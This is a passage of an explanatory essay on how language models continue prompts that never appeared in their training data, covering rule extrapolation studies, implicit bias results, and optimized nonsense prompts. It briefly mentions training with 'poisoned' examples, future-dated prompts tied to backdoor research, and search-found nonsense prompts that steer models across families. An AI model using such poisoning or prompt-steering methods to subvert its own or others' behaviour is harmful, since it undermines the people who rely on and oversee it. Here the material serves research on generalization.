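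Some users of base models report a change in this direction, saying that older models tended to write the poem and then drift into a blog post or a set of comments, while newer ones behave more like chatbots. These are only impressions, and stray chatbot text isn't the only possible cause. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, favoured web pages that resemble helpful answers when they built Olmo 3's training data, and added instruction data in midtraining. A controlled test would train two models on the same crawl, one with the AI-written pages and one without.

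The metadata experiments are the nearest evidence for prompt B, the paper dated 2050. Gao and colleagues mention earlier models trained with timestamps in front of their documents, which the future-date prompts suggested by Hubinger and colleagues would need. The invented quiz site suggests that a label can have an effect even if it never occurred in training. But the training data includes many real quiz sites from which a model could predict what another would be like, and no documents written after the data was collected.

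Researchers could run this test without waiting until 2050 by training a model only on text from before, say, 1930 and giving it a newspaper heading dated 1950. Under the typical-text reading, the model should treat the heading as fiction or a misprint. A plain predictor would try to say what a 1950 newspaper would report, and the researchers could compute its loss on the real one. They would have to check the training text for later prefaces, catalogue notes and wrongly dated scans, because a few of these could teach the model what happened after 1930 and that a late date can be genuine.

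## Whether the loss settles prompts the data could not contain

If a model is trained only on text from before 1930, its training loss doesn't depend on what it predicts after a newspaper heading dated 1950, or after any other prompt missing from the data. The expected loss does depend on predictions after missing prompts that the source of the data could have produced. Predictions after prompts the source could never produce affect neither loss, even with more data from the same source.

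Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call this non-identifiability, the statistical term for when even unlimited data can't single out one model. They argue that low loss on new text therefore can't explain some of language models' most useful abilities, and that researchers should study what decides between models that predict equally well.

### Equal numbers of a's and b's

Their example is a language whose only strings are n a's followed by n b's, such as "ab", "aabb" and "aaabbb". Two rules define it: the numbers of a's and b's match, and an a never follows a b. The string "abaa" breaks the rule about order, and nothing that comes later can repair it. A source that produces only strings of this language therefore gives the prefix "abaa" a probability of zero, and the best prediction after it is

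P(z | abaa) = P(abaa followed by z) / P(abaa) = 0 / 0

The prefix also adds nothing to the expected loss, so a model can follow it with anything at no cost.

A model could still follow the rule that "abaa" hasn't broken by adding two b's, which gives "abaabb", with three of each letter. Reizinger and colleagues call this rule extrapolation. To test for it, they trained a small transformer on strings of up to 256 letters, then prompted it with all 256 possible strings of eight letters. Only five of these prompts can begin or complete a string of the language, so the other 251 are broken.

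They also trained two versions of the model with an extra loss on broken prompts. The "helpful" examples continued each prompt until the numbers matched, while the "poisoned" ones ended with one letter too many. The extra loss covered only the continuations, so no version learned to produce the broken prompts.

| Training | Loss on the language | Broken prompts completed with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
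| Standard | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| With poisoned examples | 0.0223 | 0% |
| With helpful examples | 0.0199 | 83% |

The losses aren't exactly equal, but nobody could have predicted scores of 0 and 83 percent from a difference of 0.0024. The standard figure is an average over 20 runs with different random seeds, and their scores ranged from 34 to 63 percent.

Reizinger and colleagues compare the 43.7 percent with a chance level of zero, which they measured on untrained networks, and credit the difference to inductive bias. A stricter baseline is a model that always stops immediately, which would score 27.5 percent because 69 of the 251 broken prompts already have four a's and four b's. The standard transformer did better than that, but not by a huge margin.

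### Whether the web rules anything out

Some strings are impossible in a formal language, but almost any string of characters could turn up somewhere on the web. Reizinger and colleagues accept that very small probabilities are more realistic than exact zeros. If every string has a nonzero probability, the expected loss has a unique minimum, so on the typical-text reading every prompt has a definite best prediction.

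The exceptions come mainly from the developer's software. A tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, normally cuts a given text in only one way. If "food" is a single token, the word will never appear in the training data as "fo" followed by "od", even if the vocabulary contains both pieces. But someone who feeds tokens directly to the model can give it that pair. Prompt C, the string of twenty tokens drawn at random, may well contain a pair like this, in which case no web page could have produced exactly those tokens. If a user pastes the same characters into a program as text, the tokeniser will cut them differently, and the model will receive a different prompt that a web page could have produced.

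Developers also reserve some tokens for later use, such as markers for chat turns, and pretraining may never include them. A filter with a hard cut-off can rule out whole kinds of document. So some prompts have exactly zero probability of appearing in the training data, but few people will type one.

Prompt B, the mathematics paper dated 2050, has a probability above zero because a misprint or a work of fiction could produce it. The expected loss therefore determines a best prediction for it once someone has chosen the population of texts, though a trained model may not come close to that prediction.

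### Prompts too rare to affect the loss

KL divergence can't be negative, so a low average KL divergence limits how often a model can be badly wrong. Suppose a model's loss on fresh text is 0.01 nats per token above the minimum. Positions where the extra loss is at least 1 nat can then make up no more than 1 percent of the text, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 0.01.

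This gives some reassurance about prompt A, the plumber's sentence. Ordinary new sentences make up a large part of any crawl, so a model that handled most of them badly would have a high loss. A model with a low loss could still fail on that one sentence. Headings dated 2050 make up far less than 1 percent of the text, so a model could get every one of them wrong and still have a very low loss.

Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result about in-context learning. They start from the theory of Xie and colleagues, in which a perfect predictor of text from hidden Markov models learns a task from enough examples in its prompt. They then construct a second predictor that differs from the perfect one only after prompts with exactly n examples in the right layout. There, it takes the two most probable answers, splits their combined probability almost evenly and puts the wrong answer slightly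 ahead. The KL divergence between the two predictors satisfies

KL ≤ log [2 / (1 − δ)] × cⁿ

where δ is the wrong answer's lead. The number c is less than 1 and limits how probable the delimiter between examples can be at any step, so cⁿ limits how often the source produces a text with this layout. It shrinks exponentially as n grows. For any ε above zero, however small, a long enough prompt therefore has a predictor within ε of the truth that gives the wrong answer.

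Some invented numbers show how little the change costs. Suppose that after a list of names and nationalities ending in "Marie Curie was", the perfect predictor gives "Polish" a probability of 0.6 and "French" 0.2. The altered predictor gives them 0.399 and 0.401. Its extra loss at that position is

0.6 × log (0.6 / 0.399) + 0.2 × log (0.2 / 0.401) ≈ 0.11 nats

If one text in a billion is a list of this kind, the average loss per text rises by about a ten-billionth of a nat, which no practical test could detect.

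The proof uses a different altered predictor for each number of examples. The predictor built to fail after twenty examples would still answer correctly after nineteen, so the proof doesn't show that a single near-perfect model could lack in-context learning entirely. It also doesn't show that training would ever produce such a predictor. A real network would need a mechanism for treating lists of exactly twenty examples differently, and nothing in the data would encourage one.

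Reizinger and colleagues don't claim that real models are like this. They argue that a low loss isn't enough to explain why language models do learn from examples in a prompt. They compare inductive bias to a prior distribution over models.

### The same test on other kinds of network

If inductive bias decides what a model does with a broken prompt, networks with different designs should respond differently. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues tested this in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024), using six artificial languages, each defined by two rules. They trained transformers, LSTMs (an older design that reads one token at a time and updates a memory), a recent extension called xLSTM, and Mamba, which also carries a running summary of the text. They also trained a simple linear model, but it failed to learn the languages.

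The table gives the percentage of broken prompts that each network completed in line with the remaining rule, averaged over five runs. The "Random" column is for a program that gives every token an equal chance.

| Language | Rule still possible to keep | Random | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with b, has an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50 | 86 | 68 | 59 | 45 |
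| Some b's, then an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 7 |
| n a's, then n b's | Equal numbers | 15 | 38 | 44 | 30 | 66 |
| n a's, then n b's, then n c's | Equal numbers | 0.3 | 7 | 12 | 10 | 19 |
| Round and square brackets, properly nested | Square brackets paired and nested | 13 | 54 | 69 | 64 | 98 |
| Round and square brackets, paired in any order | Square brackets paired | 13 | 100 | 77 | 68 | 98 |

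No design was best on every language. On the language in the top row, the LSTM and the transformer had almost the same loss, 0.276 and 0.277, but the LSTM kept the rule nearly twice as often. This is a flawed example of non-identifiability, because the transformer also did badly on prompts that fitted the language, keeping the rule for 39 percent of them compared with the LSTM's 93 percent. Transformers tend to have trouble telling odd numbers from even ones, so this one had probably not learned the language properly, though that hardly affected its loss.

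The strings of n a's and n b's allow a cleaner comparison, because all four networks in the table completed the unbroken prompts perfectly and differed only on the broken ones. The transformer kept the rule much more often than the LSTM, even though its loss was slightly higher (0.022 against 0.019). Mamba's score of 30 percent is unimpressive, since the linear model scored 27.5 percent by ending every string immediately.

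Mészáros and colleagues recorded the highest accuracies rather than the final ones, and counted only completions that ended. These choices may be why their transformer scored 66 percent on a language where the earlier study's transformer averaged 43.7 percent. They make the absolute scores less informative, but the differences between designs are too large and varied for the scoring alone to explain.

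### What a rational predictor would do

So far, a high score has meant keeping the unbroken rule, but nothing in the loss favours this. Mészáros and colleagues look for a reason to prefer it, using a story about three people. Bob has a program that writes texts. His enemy Charlie gives the program an opening it could never have written and lets it continue. Alice has seen many of the program's earlier texts and has to predict the continuation. There is a right answer, because the program will do something, but the earlier texts don't contain it.

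Alice considers every program that gives next-token probabilities after any opening, including impossible ones. As in Solomonoff's universal predictor, shorter programs start with more weight. She then adjusts the weight of each program i according to how well it predicts the texts she has seen. Her prediction is the weighted average

P(z | opening, texts) = Σ w(i | texts) × pᵢ(z | opening)

Charlie wrote the opening, so it is no evidence about which program Bob has, and it doesn't change the weights as it would in Solomonoff's predictor. The story fits the ordinary use of a base model fairly well, since the user writes an opening and the model continues it.

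With enough data, Alice would reach the same answer as the typical-text reading for prompts the source could have produced. For prompts it could not have produced, many programs that fit the texts equally well disagree about the continuation. Alice could never tell these programs apart by getting more texts from Bob, so the initial weights matter however much data she has.

Suppose one program adds letters until the numbers match, whatever the opening, and another does the same except that it prints forty a's after "abaa". If the exception takes ten extra bits, the second program gets 1/1,024 the weight of the first, so Alice can be almost certain that Bob's program has no such exception.

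This is a good reason to ignore arbitrary exceptions, but it doesn't show that the simplest program keeps the rule. Bob's program might count the a's before the first b and then print b's until it has the same number. Given "abaa", it would find one a at the start and one b already printed, so it would stop, leaving three a's and one b. That program is also short. Whether it is shorter than one that compares the totals depends on the programming language, and a difference of a few bits would be enough to change Alice's prediction. Mészáros and colleagues argue only informally that their theory favours keeping the rule.

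Mészáros and colleagues have some evidence that transformers prefer simple rules. Early in training on strings of n a's followed by n b's, their transformer gave most of its probability to strings with the a's before the b's, and it only later concentrated on strings with equal numbers of each. They consider the rule about order simpler, so this fits a preference for simplicity. But this evidence comes from one language, and the order in which a network learns two rules is only indirect evidence of what it will do when a prompt breaks one of them.

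They also asked a few people to complete broken strings after seeing three examples of the language. For the language of n a's and n b's, the transformer kept the equal-numbers rule more often than the people did. They stress that the pilot was too small to support a conclusion, but it is a reminder that keeping the rule isn't the only sensible response.

### What gradient descent does with free weights

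The most exact account of which solution training reaches, when several are equally good, is for linear models. For example, a linear model might represent each prefix by three fixed numbers and predict whether the next token is a or b. It multiplies each number by a weight, and the sum of the results is the log-odds of a against b. The training data contain two prefixes, which are equally common. The prefix (1, 0, 0) is always followed by a, and (0, 1, 0) is always followed by b.

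A low loss requires a large positive weight on the first number and a large negative weight on the second. The third weight has no effect on the loss, because both training prefixes have a zero in that position. Gradient descent changes a weight only if the change would lower the loss, so the third weight stays where it started. If it started at 0, the model gives each token a 50 percent chance after a new prefix (0, 0, 1). If it started at 5, the training loss is the same, but the chance of a after that prefix is 99.3 percent.

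A new prefix can also be a mixture of familiar ones, such as (0.6, 0.4, 0). With weights of 10 and −10, the log-odds are 2, so token a has a probability of 88 percent. With weights of 50 and −50, the log-odds are 10 and the probability is 99.995 percent. Larger weights always lower the loss a little more, because no finite weights can give a token a probability of exactly zero. Training for long enough therefore makes the model nearly certain about a mixed prefix it has never seen.

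*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* proves a general version of this result. If the representation of a prefix has more dimensions than the data has distinct prefixes, and no prefix's representation is a linear combination of the others, infinitely many solutions approach the lowest possible loss. Gradient descent favours those that match the observed odds between tokens that followed a prefix, and its weights keep growing in the direction that separates those tokens by the widest margin from tokens that never followed the prefix.

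In one of the paper's illustrations, three prefixes share a vocabulary of five words, and one of the words follows only prefix A. The weights for that word end up pointing in almost the same direction as A's representation. The model would therefore also consider that word likely after a new prefix represented much like A.

Real language models don't meet the theorem's conditions. They represent each prefix with only a few thousand numbers, although there are billions of distinct prefixes, and they learn these representations during training. How a model continues the plumber's sentence presumably depends mostly on whether it represents that sentence like other sentences about mislaid tools, but the theorem takes the representations as given.

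### Falling back on the average

In the three-number example, starting from zero gave the prefix (0, 0, 1) an even split between a and b, matching how often the two tokens occurred in the data overall. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that many trained networks do something similar with unfamiliar inputs. As the researchers rotated handwritten digits further or added more noise to photographs, the networks' predictions moved towards a constant close to the best prediction possible without using the input. For a classifier, that best prediction gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training examples.

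The pattern held fairly consistently across eight datasets and three kinds of loss. Kang and colleagues attribute it to the later layers, where familiar inputs produce internal signals that line up with the directions the weights respond to. Signals from unfamiliar inputs line up less well, so they shrink from layer to layer, and the constants that the network adds at each layer come to dominate the output. In their measurements, these constants alone gave roughly the average answer.

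A language model that behaved this way would respond to a sufficiently strange prompt by predicting tokens at their overall frequencies, so it would predict many commas and "the"s. But only one of the eight datasets contained text, and the network trained on it classified product reviews rather than generating text. Kang and colleagues also say they can't yet specify exactly when networks revert to the average. Adversarial inputs, which are designed to mislead a network, were an exception to this tendency.

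The two accounts make predictions about different kinds of unseen prompt. If a network represents a prompt as a mixture of familiar ones, long training may make it overconfident. If the prompt's representation has little in common with those of familiar prompts, the network may predict the average. Reading the prompt isn't enough to tell which case applies, because that depends on the representation the network has learned.

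### Orbits without forces

Two networks that make identical predictions on every possible prompt can still differ in ways that matter to a developer who plans to train them further. Reizinger and colleagues point out that different weights can produce the same predictions, and that the same further training can then make the networks behave differently. They cite an experiment in which solutions with the same pretraining loss differed by 10 percent in accuracy on a later task.

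Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, use further training to find out what a network has learned. They trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits accurately even in new solar systems. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples to output the force of gravity on a planet. By Newton's law, this force points towards the sun and weakens with the square of the distance. The transformer predicted the forces poorly, and the formula the researchers fitted to its predictions was nonsensical and changed depending on which part of the data they used.

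Kepler could predict orbits from geometric patterns, such as the rule that each planet follows an ellipse, before Newton explained them. The loss on positions is the same whether a model has learned Kepler's patterns or Newton's laws, as long as both give the right positions. The difference shows when a prompt asks for the force on a planet, which Newton's laws give and Kepler's patterns don't.

To test other networks, Vafa and colleagues developed a general method called the inductive bias probe. It starts with a hypothesis about what a network has learned, such as that it treats a list of Othello moves as a position on the board. The researchers give every position a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network on a few labelled games. They then check how it labels other games, and repeat the procedure with new random labels. A network that generalises by position should give the same label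 to lists of moves that lead to the same position, and often give different labels to lists that lead to different positions. The second check is needed because a network that labelled everything 0 would pass the first.

The Othello networks did poorly. They tended to generalise by treating different positions alike if the same moves were legal next. This fits the training objective closely, since knowing the legal moves helps most with predicting the next token. It also qualifies the evidence that researchers can read the state of the board from such a network's activations, because a network can contain that information without relying on it when it learns a new task.

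These experiments changed the networks' weights, so they don't directly show what a fixed model does with an unseen prompt. They do count against a common argument for optimism about plain prediction, that a model that predicts a text very well must have learned the process behind it. The orbit model predicted very well but had apparently learned a collection of shortcuts.

### Nonsense that works like a sentence

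On the typical-text reading, the best continuation of the random string in prompt C is probably more gibberish. A language model that reverted to the average would instead predict tokens at their overall frequencies. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, studied nonsense prompts that produce neither result. A computer search selected each prompt because a model continued it much as it would continue some ordinary sentence. For a small model trained on children's stories, the prompt matched to a sentence about Tom playing in the grass began "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles".

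They collected such prompts for that model and for 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters, some base models and others trained to follow instructions. Their standard of similarity was fairly loose. They kept a prompt if replacing the sentence with nonsense lowered the log-probability of the sentence's continuations by no more than 10 nats on average, so a continuation could become about 22,000 times less probable and still count as similar.

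Most of a prompt's effect came from one or two tokens, often the punctuation mark at the end. For the two models whose training data Melamed and colleagues had, the nonsense prompts also used tokens that were rarer in that data than those in the sentences. A simple classifier using a model's activations could distinguish nonsense prompts from sentences with high accuracy. So the models represented the two kinds of prompt differently, even though their predictions were similar.

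This is a failure by the typical-text standard, because hardly anyone who wrote that string about Bee and Dickie would continue with the story about Tom. The error adds almost nothing to the training loss, because such strings almost never occur. The proof about in-context learning allows this kind of error, but here it occurs in trained models.

Prompt C is a random draw, whereas Melamed and colleagues studied strings that a search had selected for their effect, so a model may well respond to C quite differently. But a reader couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of string apart, and the loss doesn't distinguish them either. Melamed and colleagues cite earlier work in which nonsense prompts found on one model often worked on models from other families. This would be hard to explain if responses to nonsense depended only on the accidents of a single training run. The prompts probably transfer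 because the models have similar training data and inductive biases.
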